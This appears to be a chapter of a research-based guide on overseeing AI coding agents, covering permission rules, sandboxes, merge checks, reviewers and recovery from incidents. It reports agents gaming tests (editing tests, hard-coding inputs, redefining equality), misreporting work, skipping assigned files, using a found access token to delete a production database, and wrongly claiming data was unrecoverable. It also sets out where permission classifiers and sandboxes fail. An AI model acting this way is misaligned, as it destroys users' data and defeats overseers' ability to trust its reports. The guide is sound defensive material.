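Permission rules determine whether the harness allows a tool call, refuses it or asks the user. The appendix of *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) contains a Claude Code settings file meant to block all web access. It bans the two built-in web tools, but shell programs such as `curl` and `wget` can also reach the web, so it bans those separately. Because the file allows shell commands in general, a Python script could still open a connection without matching any of these bans. The file also turns on the sandbox, which could stop that connection at a lower level.

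A repository can contain its own settings file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this file can't turn on automatic approval or the mode that bypasses permission checks, which reduces the risk that downloading a project will loosen permissions.

Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved actions are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

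Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may just be because there is more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command, but a few substantial questions are probably a better use of a reviewer's attention than dozens of small ones.

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that decides whether each action is safe and authorized by the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, gives the first error rates. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a separate stress test.

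| Who or what approved the actions | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One planted command each, 1,053 in total | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, August | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
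| Auto mode, separate stress test | 128 scenarios with ambiguous permission | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is Anthropic's most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A stricter first stage would have missed only 6.6%, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

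Many of the misses in the stress test involved file edits. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier because the user can review them later. It would therefore let an agent edit `migrations/` unless a separate permission rule or hook blocked the edit. Permission rules apply before the classifier, except for very broad allow rules, which auto mode ignores. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

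### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox restricts every program the agent starts, so it doesn't depend on recognizing particular commands. Liu and Han needed one for their benchmark because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked every network connection except the one to the model.

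A sandbox doesn't protect anything left inside it. Dhuri's container could reach only the model provider and the mock service, but it accidentally held access keys for four AI providers, and one agent printed all of them while listing its settings. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A team can need fewer exceptions to the isolation by giving the agent a test database and installing the project's dependencies before the run.

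### The same model in different harnesses

Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores rose after its February upgrade, but it did not say by how much. It changed the environments and token limits along with the harness, so how much the harness contributed is unknown.

Liu and Han ran the best-controlled comparison so far. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as running the agent again. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model.

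There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, at least partly because of the cut-off replies, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. For the same model, the difference in cost between harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of four. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern on 50 tasks, where pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points and tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

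These studies measured whether the code worked, which may depend less on the harness than compliance does. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had similar resolve rates in Claude Code and OpenCode but worked differently in each, which could affect whether it follows rules about procedure. In ANCHOR, one model met barely half as many constraints in one harness as in the other.

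*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well eight models follow instructions from every source a harness supplies, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, context files and the user's request. Its 217 tasks average about 33 checks each. Models passed 80–86% of the checks, but passed every check in only 10–28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.4% of tasks in Claude Code, 20.0% in Kilo and 40.2% in Droid.

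The three harnesses must have had different sets of tasks, so some of the gap between those three figures may come from the tasks. If every task had run in all three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.5's overall pass rate on the checks would be the average of its three rates, 89.4%, but it is 85.6%.

Ding and colleagues also wrote 32 tasks, each with one deliberate conflict between instructions. When project documentation contradicted the system prompt, models followed the system prompt in 61–94% of cases. When it contradicted the user, they followed the user in 67–96%. A model is therefore likely to follow a careless request over a rule in the repository's documentation, which is another reason to enforce important rules.

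In a further experiment, the researchers told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks with full compliance rose by 7.2 to 16.8 percentage points, but even then the best model fully complied in only 45.6% of these tasks. A hook can give this kind of feedback automatically for any rule that a program can check.

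## Checking a change before it is merged

Hooks and sandboxes act while the agent is working. Once it has finished, the change needs further checks before it is merged. Some of the evidence for those checks, including any new tests and the final report, comes from the agent itself.

### Five checks in order of cost

Running the cheapest checks first makes sense, because every change they reject saves a slower reviewer some time.

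| Check | Constraints it can cover | Evidence it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, types and path rules | Layout, type errors, banned imports, permitted folders | Diff and final files | Anything that depends on what the code means |
| Existing tests | Behaviour the project has already specified | The running program | New behaviour, and rules that don't affect behaviour |
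| Project-specific constraint checks | Changelog entries, compatibility, required commands | Diff, plus the trajectory for commands and their order | Rules that nobody has turned into a check |
| Language-model reviewer | Design decisions and conventions, if it has them in writing | Diff and nearby code, plus the trajectory if supplied | Partly met requirements, and the order of work |
| Human reviewer | Unwritten decisions, and whether the project wants the change at all | Usually the diff and the agent's report | Anything recorded only in the trajectory |

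Programs can do more of this checking than the table might suggest. ANCHOR, the benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, uses eight kinds of program check. The checks on changed paths, number of files, number of lines and imports need only the diff, as do most text-pattern searches. The other three use the trajectory to check whether a command ran, which options it had, and whether actions came in the required order.

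In Dang and colleagues' runs, about half of the violations in working changes were visible only in the trajectory. A team that wants to catch these violations has to save the trajectory, remove any passwords from it and make it available to the checks.

Some rules about procedure exist to ensure a result that the team can check directly. If agents must run the full test suite before finishing, the merge check can run the suite itself. If a regression test must fail before the fix, the merge check can run the new test on the old code, as FrontierCode does. A change doesn't show whether the agent followed a rule such as "do not open customer records", so to check that rule the team needs the trajectory or the access logs of the system that holds the records.

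### Passing the tests without doing the work

An agent can make a test pass by changing the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving agents tasks whose tests contradict the written request. The request might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The prompt told agents to follow the request, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

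On tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in only 2.9% of small, single-file exercises with one wrong value. The agents used four methods:

- They edited or deleted the test.
- They wrote code for the test's exact input, such as `if x == 7: return False`.
- They redefined what "equal" means for a returned value, so that every comparison succeeded.
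- They counted calls to the function and returned different answers each time.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, which a reviewer can see in the diff. OpenAI's models did this too, but they also used three other methods that leave the test files unchanged.

These results date from October 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares current models on reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on its results.

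| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread is wide enough to matter when choosing a model. Small differences near the top matter less because each figure averages 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the two Claude results could reflect cheating concentrated in one scenario or occasional cheating in several.

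Gray Swan's definition covers more than test tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The scores therefore don't measure how likely a model is to weaken a project's tests, and they can't be compared directly with the ImpossibleBench rates, which come from tasks with no honest way to pass.

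Data from ordinary use suggest that agents seldom weaken monitoring or review in serious ways. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language-model judge to examine real coding sessions, most of them from the public collection SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission in a way the judge rated severe, meaning blatant or consequential. The rate was 0.0% in 3,671 sessions from Zhang's organization, Transluce, so it can vary a lot between groups of users.

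### Reports of work that didn't happen

In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It removed a failing test that it couldn't convert, noted this in its private reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅". The diff showed the deletion, but someone who read only the summary wouldn't have known about it.

Less serious inaccuracies are much more common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 agent reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. Zhang's judge found severe overselling in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two studies used different units and methods, but the gap is probably mainly because Yang and colleagues also counted smaller errors,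 such as a wrong number of files.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims by agents that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, while only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. Users may be less likely to notice a misreported check, so the true share could be higher.

In the records, agents often base a claim on a real check that doesn't support it. One agent filtered the output of Biome, a formatting and lint tool, to show only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run found one. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after a health check that had examined the previous version. A third agent's work passed 225 tests, but the agent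 pushed it to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of agent time (median 5.6). These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

Asking the agent whether it broke the rules isn't a dependable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five models each did 475 cybersecurity runs and tried to cheat in 7.8–14.1% of them, and that they didn't always admit it when asked.

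A separate model can check the report against the trajectory. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that runs on GPT-6 Astra and looks for the kinds of error they had found. They compared it with the same model given only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The published rates imply these approximate counts for 2,356 claims, of which about 484 were unfaithful:

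| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

Specific instructions clearly helped. The detector's designers also labelled the test data, so some of its advantage may come from sharing their definition of an unfaithful claim. One of its false alarms was about a claim that `npm install` had created a lock file. The command normally does this, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

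For checks that a program can run, the simplest solution is to ignore the agent's account and run them again.

### Keeping tests out of the agent's reach

Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests lowered it to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still cheat by writing code for a test's exact input.

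Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on small exercises with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.

Agents also cheated less when they could end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. This partly supports giving an agent explicit stopping conditions, as in the request for the fictional billing program.

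A team can let the agent see most of the tests and keep a few in a separate repository that it can't read. The merge check runs both sets. The hidden tests should use different inputs from the visible ones, so that code written for a visible test's exact values will fail.

The check should also use the owners' version of the visible tests. For the billing program, the core of it could be:

```bash
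# BASE is the commit from which the agent started
rm -rf tests
git checkout "$BASE" -- tests pyproject.toml || exit 1
pytest tests
```

The script deletes the agent's version of the test folder, restores the original along with the file that contains the test settings, and runs the original tests on the new code. It deletes the folder first because `git checkout` alone would leave any files the agent had added. One of these could be a `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically and which can skip tests or change their results. A path rule should also flag new files with that name elsewhere in the project.

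A second run then uses the agent's version of the test folder, to include the agent's new tests. If the original tests fail and the edited ones pass, a person has to decide whether the agent weakened a test or the task required different behaviour.

The script and the list of required checks must come from somewhere the pull request can't change. The check should run in a fresh environment, because the agent may have altered installed packages or cached results in the one it used. It should also compare the numbers of tests run and skipped with the same counts for the main branch.

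A team can test whether a particular agent takes shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding and terminal tasks so that a program can identify cheating without a human or model judge. A team could do something similar by leaving an expected answer in a file the agent doesn't need for the task, then searching the record of the agent's actions for any attempt to open it.

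### How well a language-model judge matches people

When no program can decide whether a change meets a constraint, a language model can judge it. Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts of ANCHOR's judge with the majority verdicts of five senior engineers on 480 items. The engineers marked each item as a pass or a fail without seeing the judge's answer.

The judge agreed with the majority on 89.4% of items. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

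κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge's kappa was 0.78. With an observed agreement of 89.4%, this implies a chance agreement of about 52%, since (0.894 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.78. The engineers' kappa with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.83.

Kappa between the judge and the engineers was 0.86 for items that a simple rule could decide and 0.69 for items about the order of work or which constraint takes priority. If chance agreement was also about 52% for the second group, the judge and the engineers disagreed on roughly 15% of those items.

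Most of the disagreements followed three patterns:

- In 41.2%, the agent had met only part of a requirement. For example, it listed the files it had changed but not the commands it had run, and the judge tended to pass it anyway.
- In 26.7%, the agent had done the right things in the wrong order. The judge sometimes accepted a bug reproduction that came after the first edit.
- In 19.4%, the agent had acknowledged a constraint in its final report without acting on it, and the judge was more lenient than the engineers.

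All three errors favour the agent, so a team that relies on such a judge will probably overestimate compliance. Splitting each requirement into separate questions should help with the first error. A program can compare the times of the two actions to address the second. The judge could work from the recorded actions, without the final report, to address the third. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these remedies.

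A judge may also do worse when an agent cheats cleverly. In ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on small exercises but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

### What AI code reviewers catch

Estimates of the share of bugs that AI reviewers find vary widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best systems found about a third of the known defects in its 584 cases. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) has 1,800 review tasks. Its best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards, counting only its top five comments.

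The two benchmarks use different bugs, models and methods of matching a comment to a bug, so the true figure for any one project could be anywhere in this range. Both measure only bugs, so they don't show how many violations of a project's own constraints a reviewer would catch.

Developers' opinions of a tool's comments are a poor substitute for such a test. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A tool that makes only high-confidence comments can seem excellent while missing nearly all defects. The first version, *CR-Bench* (2026), describes the opposite problem, in which reviewers that find more defects also produce more comments that developers can't act on.

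When most changes are correct, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on short functions. If 10% of functions were defective, 34.7% or 59.2% of rejections would involve correct code, depending on which version of the correctness labels is used. If 30% were defective, the figures would fall to 12.1% and 27.3%. These results are for a prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Asking for the verdict alone produced fewer false alarms, but a rejection without a reason is less useful to the developer.

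Developers ignore many AI comments, whether or not they are correct. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which roughly 60–70% of comments from language models remained unresolved.

The reviewer that used Claude Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its turns, so the team's own checks should run the tests and give the reviewer the results. In some cases, the study's reviewers also relied on a misleading pull request description. The coding agent usually writes that description, so it may be worth having the reviewer check the change without it first.

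An AI reviewer can also skip files it was asked to read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. A program can detect skipped files by comparing the files the agent opened with those it was supposed to read.

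Models can miss many defects even when a change is reviewed repeatedly. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on reviews with several rounds of discussion and revision, and most still missed many of the defects.

### Human review as the volume grows

A human reviewer may know about decisions that nobody wrote down, but the number of changes has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites a count of more than 400,000 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex alone within two months of its release. Each change may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

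*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2024–2025 AIDev subset of agents' pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest. A person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

This looks less alarming when compared with human work in the same repositories. The second row of the table combines their counts of human-only and mixed reviews.

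| Measure | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a review in which a person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human review comments that were instructions to an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In these repositories, people took part in reviews of agents' work about as often as in reviews of human work. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions such as "fix the lint failure". These show that someone was directing the agent, but not necessarily that they had evaluated its code. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review include brief ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

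A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change, because a developer may read the code on their own machine before merging it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also points out that studies based on AIDev reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and repositories they include and which thresholds they use.

None of these studies measures how many violations people miss as their workload grows. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Approving a command takes less thought than reviewing a diff, but reviewers probably tire too. It is therefore better to reserve human review for the changes that need judgment than to spread it over all of them.

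### What 200 changes look like after each check

Suppose an agent produces 200 changes, 40 of which break a constraint. Automatic checks catch 24 of those 40, and a reviewer then catches half of the remaining 16.

| Stage | Bad changes caught | Bad changes left | All changes left | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | 40 | 200 | 20.0% |
| After automatic checks | 24 | 16 | 176 | 9.1% |
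| After the reviewer | 8 | 8 | 168 | 4.8% |

The team merges 168 changes, of which 8 (4.8%) are still bad. This assumes that the checks reject no good changes and that nobody resubmits a rejected one.

The result depends on the reviewer catching half of what the automatic checks missed. Testing the reviewer on ordinary changes wouldn't establish that they can do this. If the reviewer, working alone, would catch 20 of the original 40, the result depends on which 20, and the table shows by how much.

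| Reviewer's catches among the 24 the checks found | Among the 16 they missed | Bad changes merged | Share of merged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 4 of 164 | 2.4% |
| 12 | 8 | 8 of 168 | 4.8% |
| 18 | 2 | 14 of 174 | 8.0% |
| 20 | 0 | 16 of 176 | 9.1% |

In the last row, the reviewer has the same 50% catch rate as in the other rows but adds nothing, because it misses every bad change that the automatic checks miss. Both are likely to miss bad changes that leave evidence only in the trajectory. If 20 of the 40 bad changes are of this kind and nothing reads the trajectory, even perfect checks of the diff will let all 20 through, and 11.1% of the 180 merged changes will be bad.

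Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. The Claude Opus 5 reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging, so AI and human reviewers don't miss all the same things. But it found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught earlier, which suggests that the bugs people miss tend to be harder for AI as well. A second reviewer that uses the same model and sees the same diff is likely to miss more of the same bugs as the first. Giving it different evidence, such as the trajectory or the record of past design decisions, is more promising than showing it the same material.

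Later checks also see fewer bad changes, so a larger share of their rejections are false alarms. In the example, only 9.1% of the changes that reach the reviewer are bad. If the ratio of its false-alarm rate to its catch rate matched the more favourable figures for short functions, it would reject about 5 good changes along with the 8 bad ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistaken. Had it reviewed the changes before the automatic checks, when 20% were bad, about a fifth would have been.

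A team can measure how often its reviewer misses the same violations as its automatic checks by collecting violations that got past the checks and mixing them, unmarked, into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer catches 2 of 16, adding an automatic check for the most common kind of missed violation will probably help more than adding another reviewer.

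## Preparing to undo what the agent gets wrong

Some bad changes will get past the checks, like the 8 of 168 in the last example, and a harmful command can do damage before any merge check runs. How hard the damage is to undo depends on how far it reached.

A bad change is easiest to undo when it exists only in version control, the system (usually Git) that stores a project's history. The command `git revert` adds a commit that cancels an earlier one.

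Other changes have effects outside the repository. Reverting a migration script doesn't change the database back, and no commit can recall a published package or a sent email. Someone has to write a second migration, publish a corrected version or send another message. Corruption can also spread unnoticed. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In one, a shell command from Claude Code put an invisible null byte into a text file. The user noticed days later, after the file had reached the shared repository and the backups, so restoring from backup restored the corruption too.

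An agent's mistake is hardest to undo when it destroys something that version control never held, such as a database, a file outside the repository or uncommitted work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzed 207 public reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involving agents' file access. About 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. Among the reports that made the outcome clear, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Committed work is also at risk, because Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete.

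Rewinding an agent's conversation removes turns from the prompt, but it doesn't undo file writes or requests to outside services, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents.

### Four incidents from instruction to recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), but the agent deleted live records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Its development work shared a database with the live site, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which later rebuilt the incident as an experiment. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission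 and told him that nothing could be restored. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes that last claim as incorrect and reports that it delayed recovery.

The deleted data was almost certainly recovered, though reports differ. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, write that Replit's rollback restored it. Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and said the platform had backups and a one-click restore. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, but that summary is machine-written.

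PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. The founder's first-hand account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, was written about 30 hours later. Railway, the hosting company, gave its own first-hand account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before they go live. By Crane's account, the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When a credential didn't match, the agent found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. This took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

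The two accounts disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, says Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says it had access to the whole account, and that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, though the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's account is probably more reliable, because Railway runs the token system. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. Crane's complaint is still partly justified, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, only limit where a token works, so one created to manage domains could still delete volumes there.

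Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The volume's backups appeared to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. Railway then recovered all the data from its offsite disaster backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. The three months of bookings that Crane's post described as missing were therefore recovered, but his customers had to work without them that weekend.

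The accounts of the next two incidents are based on what a user wrote on Reddit. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands while it reworked some pages. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. One Prisma command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before replaying old migrations. The agent gave this command the address of the live database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

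Within minutes the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources restored much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site. Prisma has since changed the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command.

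In September 2026, a developer reported in a post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. The agent was repairing software that analyzes stock options. It deleted the files while rebuilding a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

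A junction is an entry on a Windows disk that looks like a folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. In this invented layout, the test environment uses the project's real data without copying it:

```text
C:\test-env\
    settings.json
    data  -->  C:\project\data    (junction)
```

To delete a folder, a program usually empties each subfolder and then removes it. When it reaches the junction `data`, it should remove only the link. If it treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it follows the link and deletes the real files in `C:\project\data`, even though the command named only `C:\test-env`. In the September case, the deletion also damaged Git's store of past versions, so the developer couldn't recover the history. Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup.

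### What decided the loss

| Incident | What the agent could reach | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Live data, through a shared database | The platform's backups | Restored |
| PocketOS | Production, through an account-wide token | The host's offsite copies | Restored after two days |
| July mix-up | The live database, by direct connection | Backups and other sources | Partly restored |
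| September deletion | Live files, through junctions | No remote copy reported | Files and Git history lost |

In each case, work meant for development or testing could reach live data. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this by rebuilding the Replit incident offline in two versions, one where the project's tests used the production database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the runs where tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 runs where they used the temporary one. Across 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents, differences between the reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained 2%. Separating the environments is therefore likely to prevent more losses of this kind than switching models.

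Separation also has to cover credentials. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models on nine database systems, and in some trials the researchers left an administrator's password in an application table. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20, mostly to make a change that its own account wasn't permitted to make. This is close to what happened at PocketOS, though larger models may behave differently.

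Backups help only if the agent can't delete them. Kaya and colleagues recorded a permanent loss in 392 trials, and in 215 of those the only thing lost was a backup table stored beside the original. One task was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the backup. When the researchers instead applied a fixed set of mistakes to four relational databases, each vendor's minimum backup procedure recovered all the protected rows. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore.

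PocketOS depended on copies it didn't control. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had asked about a volume deleted through the same interface, and an employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, a customer who had lost data to a database command asked for the same help. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

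Fast detection couldn't have prevented the September deletion, which took less than two minutes. It matters more when damage spreads or backups expire. If a team keeps daily backups for seven days and discovers a corrupted file ten days after the corruption, every remaining backup contains the corrupted version. In Yan's 30 episodes, no report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred.

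These incidents don't show how often agents cause such losses, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm, and people are more likely to write about dramatic failures. Wang and colleagues found that their five models repeated the original mistake in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. But every one of those runs contained a hazard that had already caused an incident, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

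### How well agents recover on their own

Agents correct many of their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models, most of them from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, typically within five steps. Before recovery became impossible, error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

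After the step from which it never recovered, the agent stopped promptly in only 18% of cases. In another 24%, it mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of the failed runs, it fabricated evidence of success. The researchers identified the step in hindsight, by the agent's failure to recover on its own, so an outside correction might still have saved some of these runs.

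Corrections don't always work. *Wink* (2026) studied coding agents that had been told to change course and found that when they failed to recover, the most common reason was that they disregarded the correction (37%). The most common kind of recovery was escaping an infinite loop (39%).

An agent can't repair damage that it doesn't recognize. In the file incidents studied by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash also omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

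Agents seem more likely to ask permission when the danger is stated. Wang and colleagues ran Codex CLI and Claude Code three times each on the Replit scenario, with approval prompts turned off. Both asked permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted anything. Six clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%, assuming both agents have the same rate. In another scenario, some files were only placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. Both agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals in all six runs.

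Showing agents the effects of their commands may help them undo their mistakes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that takes a snapshot after each command and lists what changed. Agents using it noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them because YoloFS holds all changes back until the user accepts them. The test was small and covered only files.

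Letting an agent repair its own damage can make things worse. One user in Yan's study typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then tried to reverse its changes with a `git checkout` command that can destroy unsaved work, without first checking for any.

### A recovery procedure

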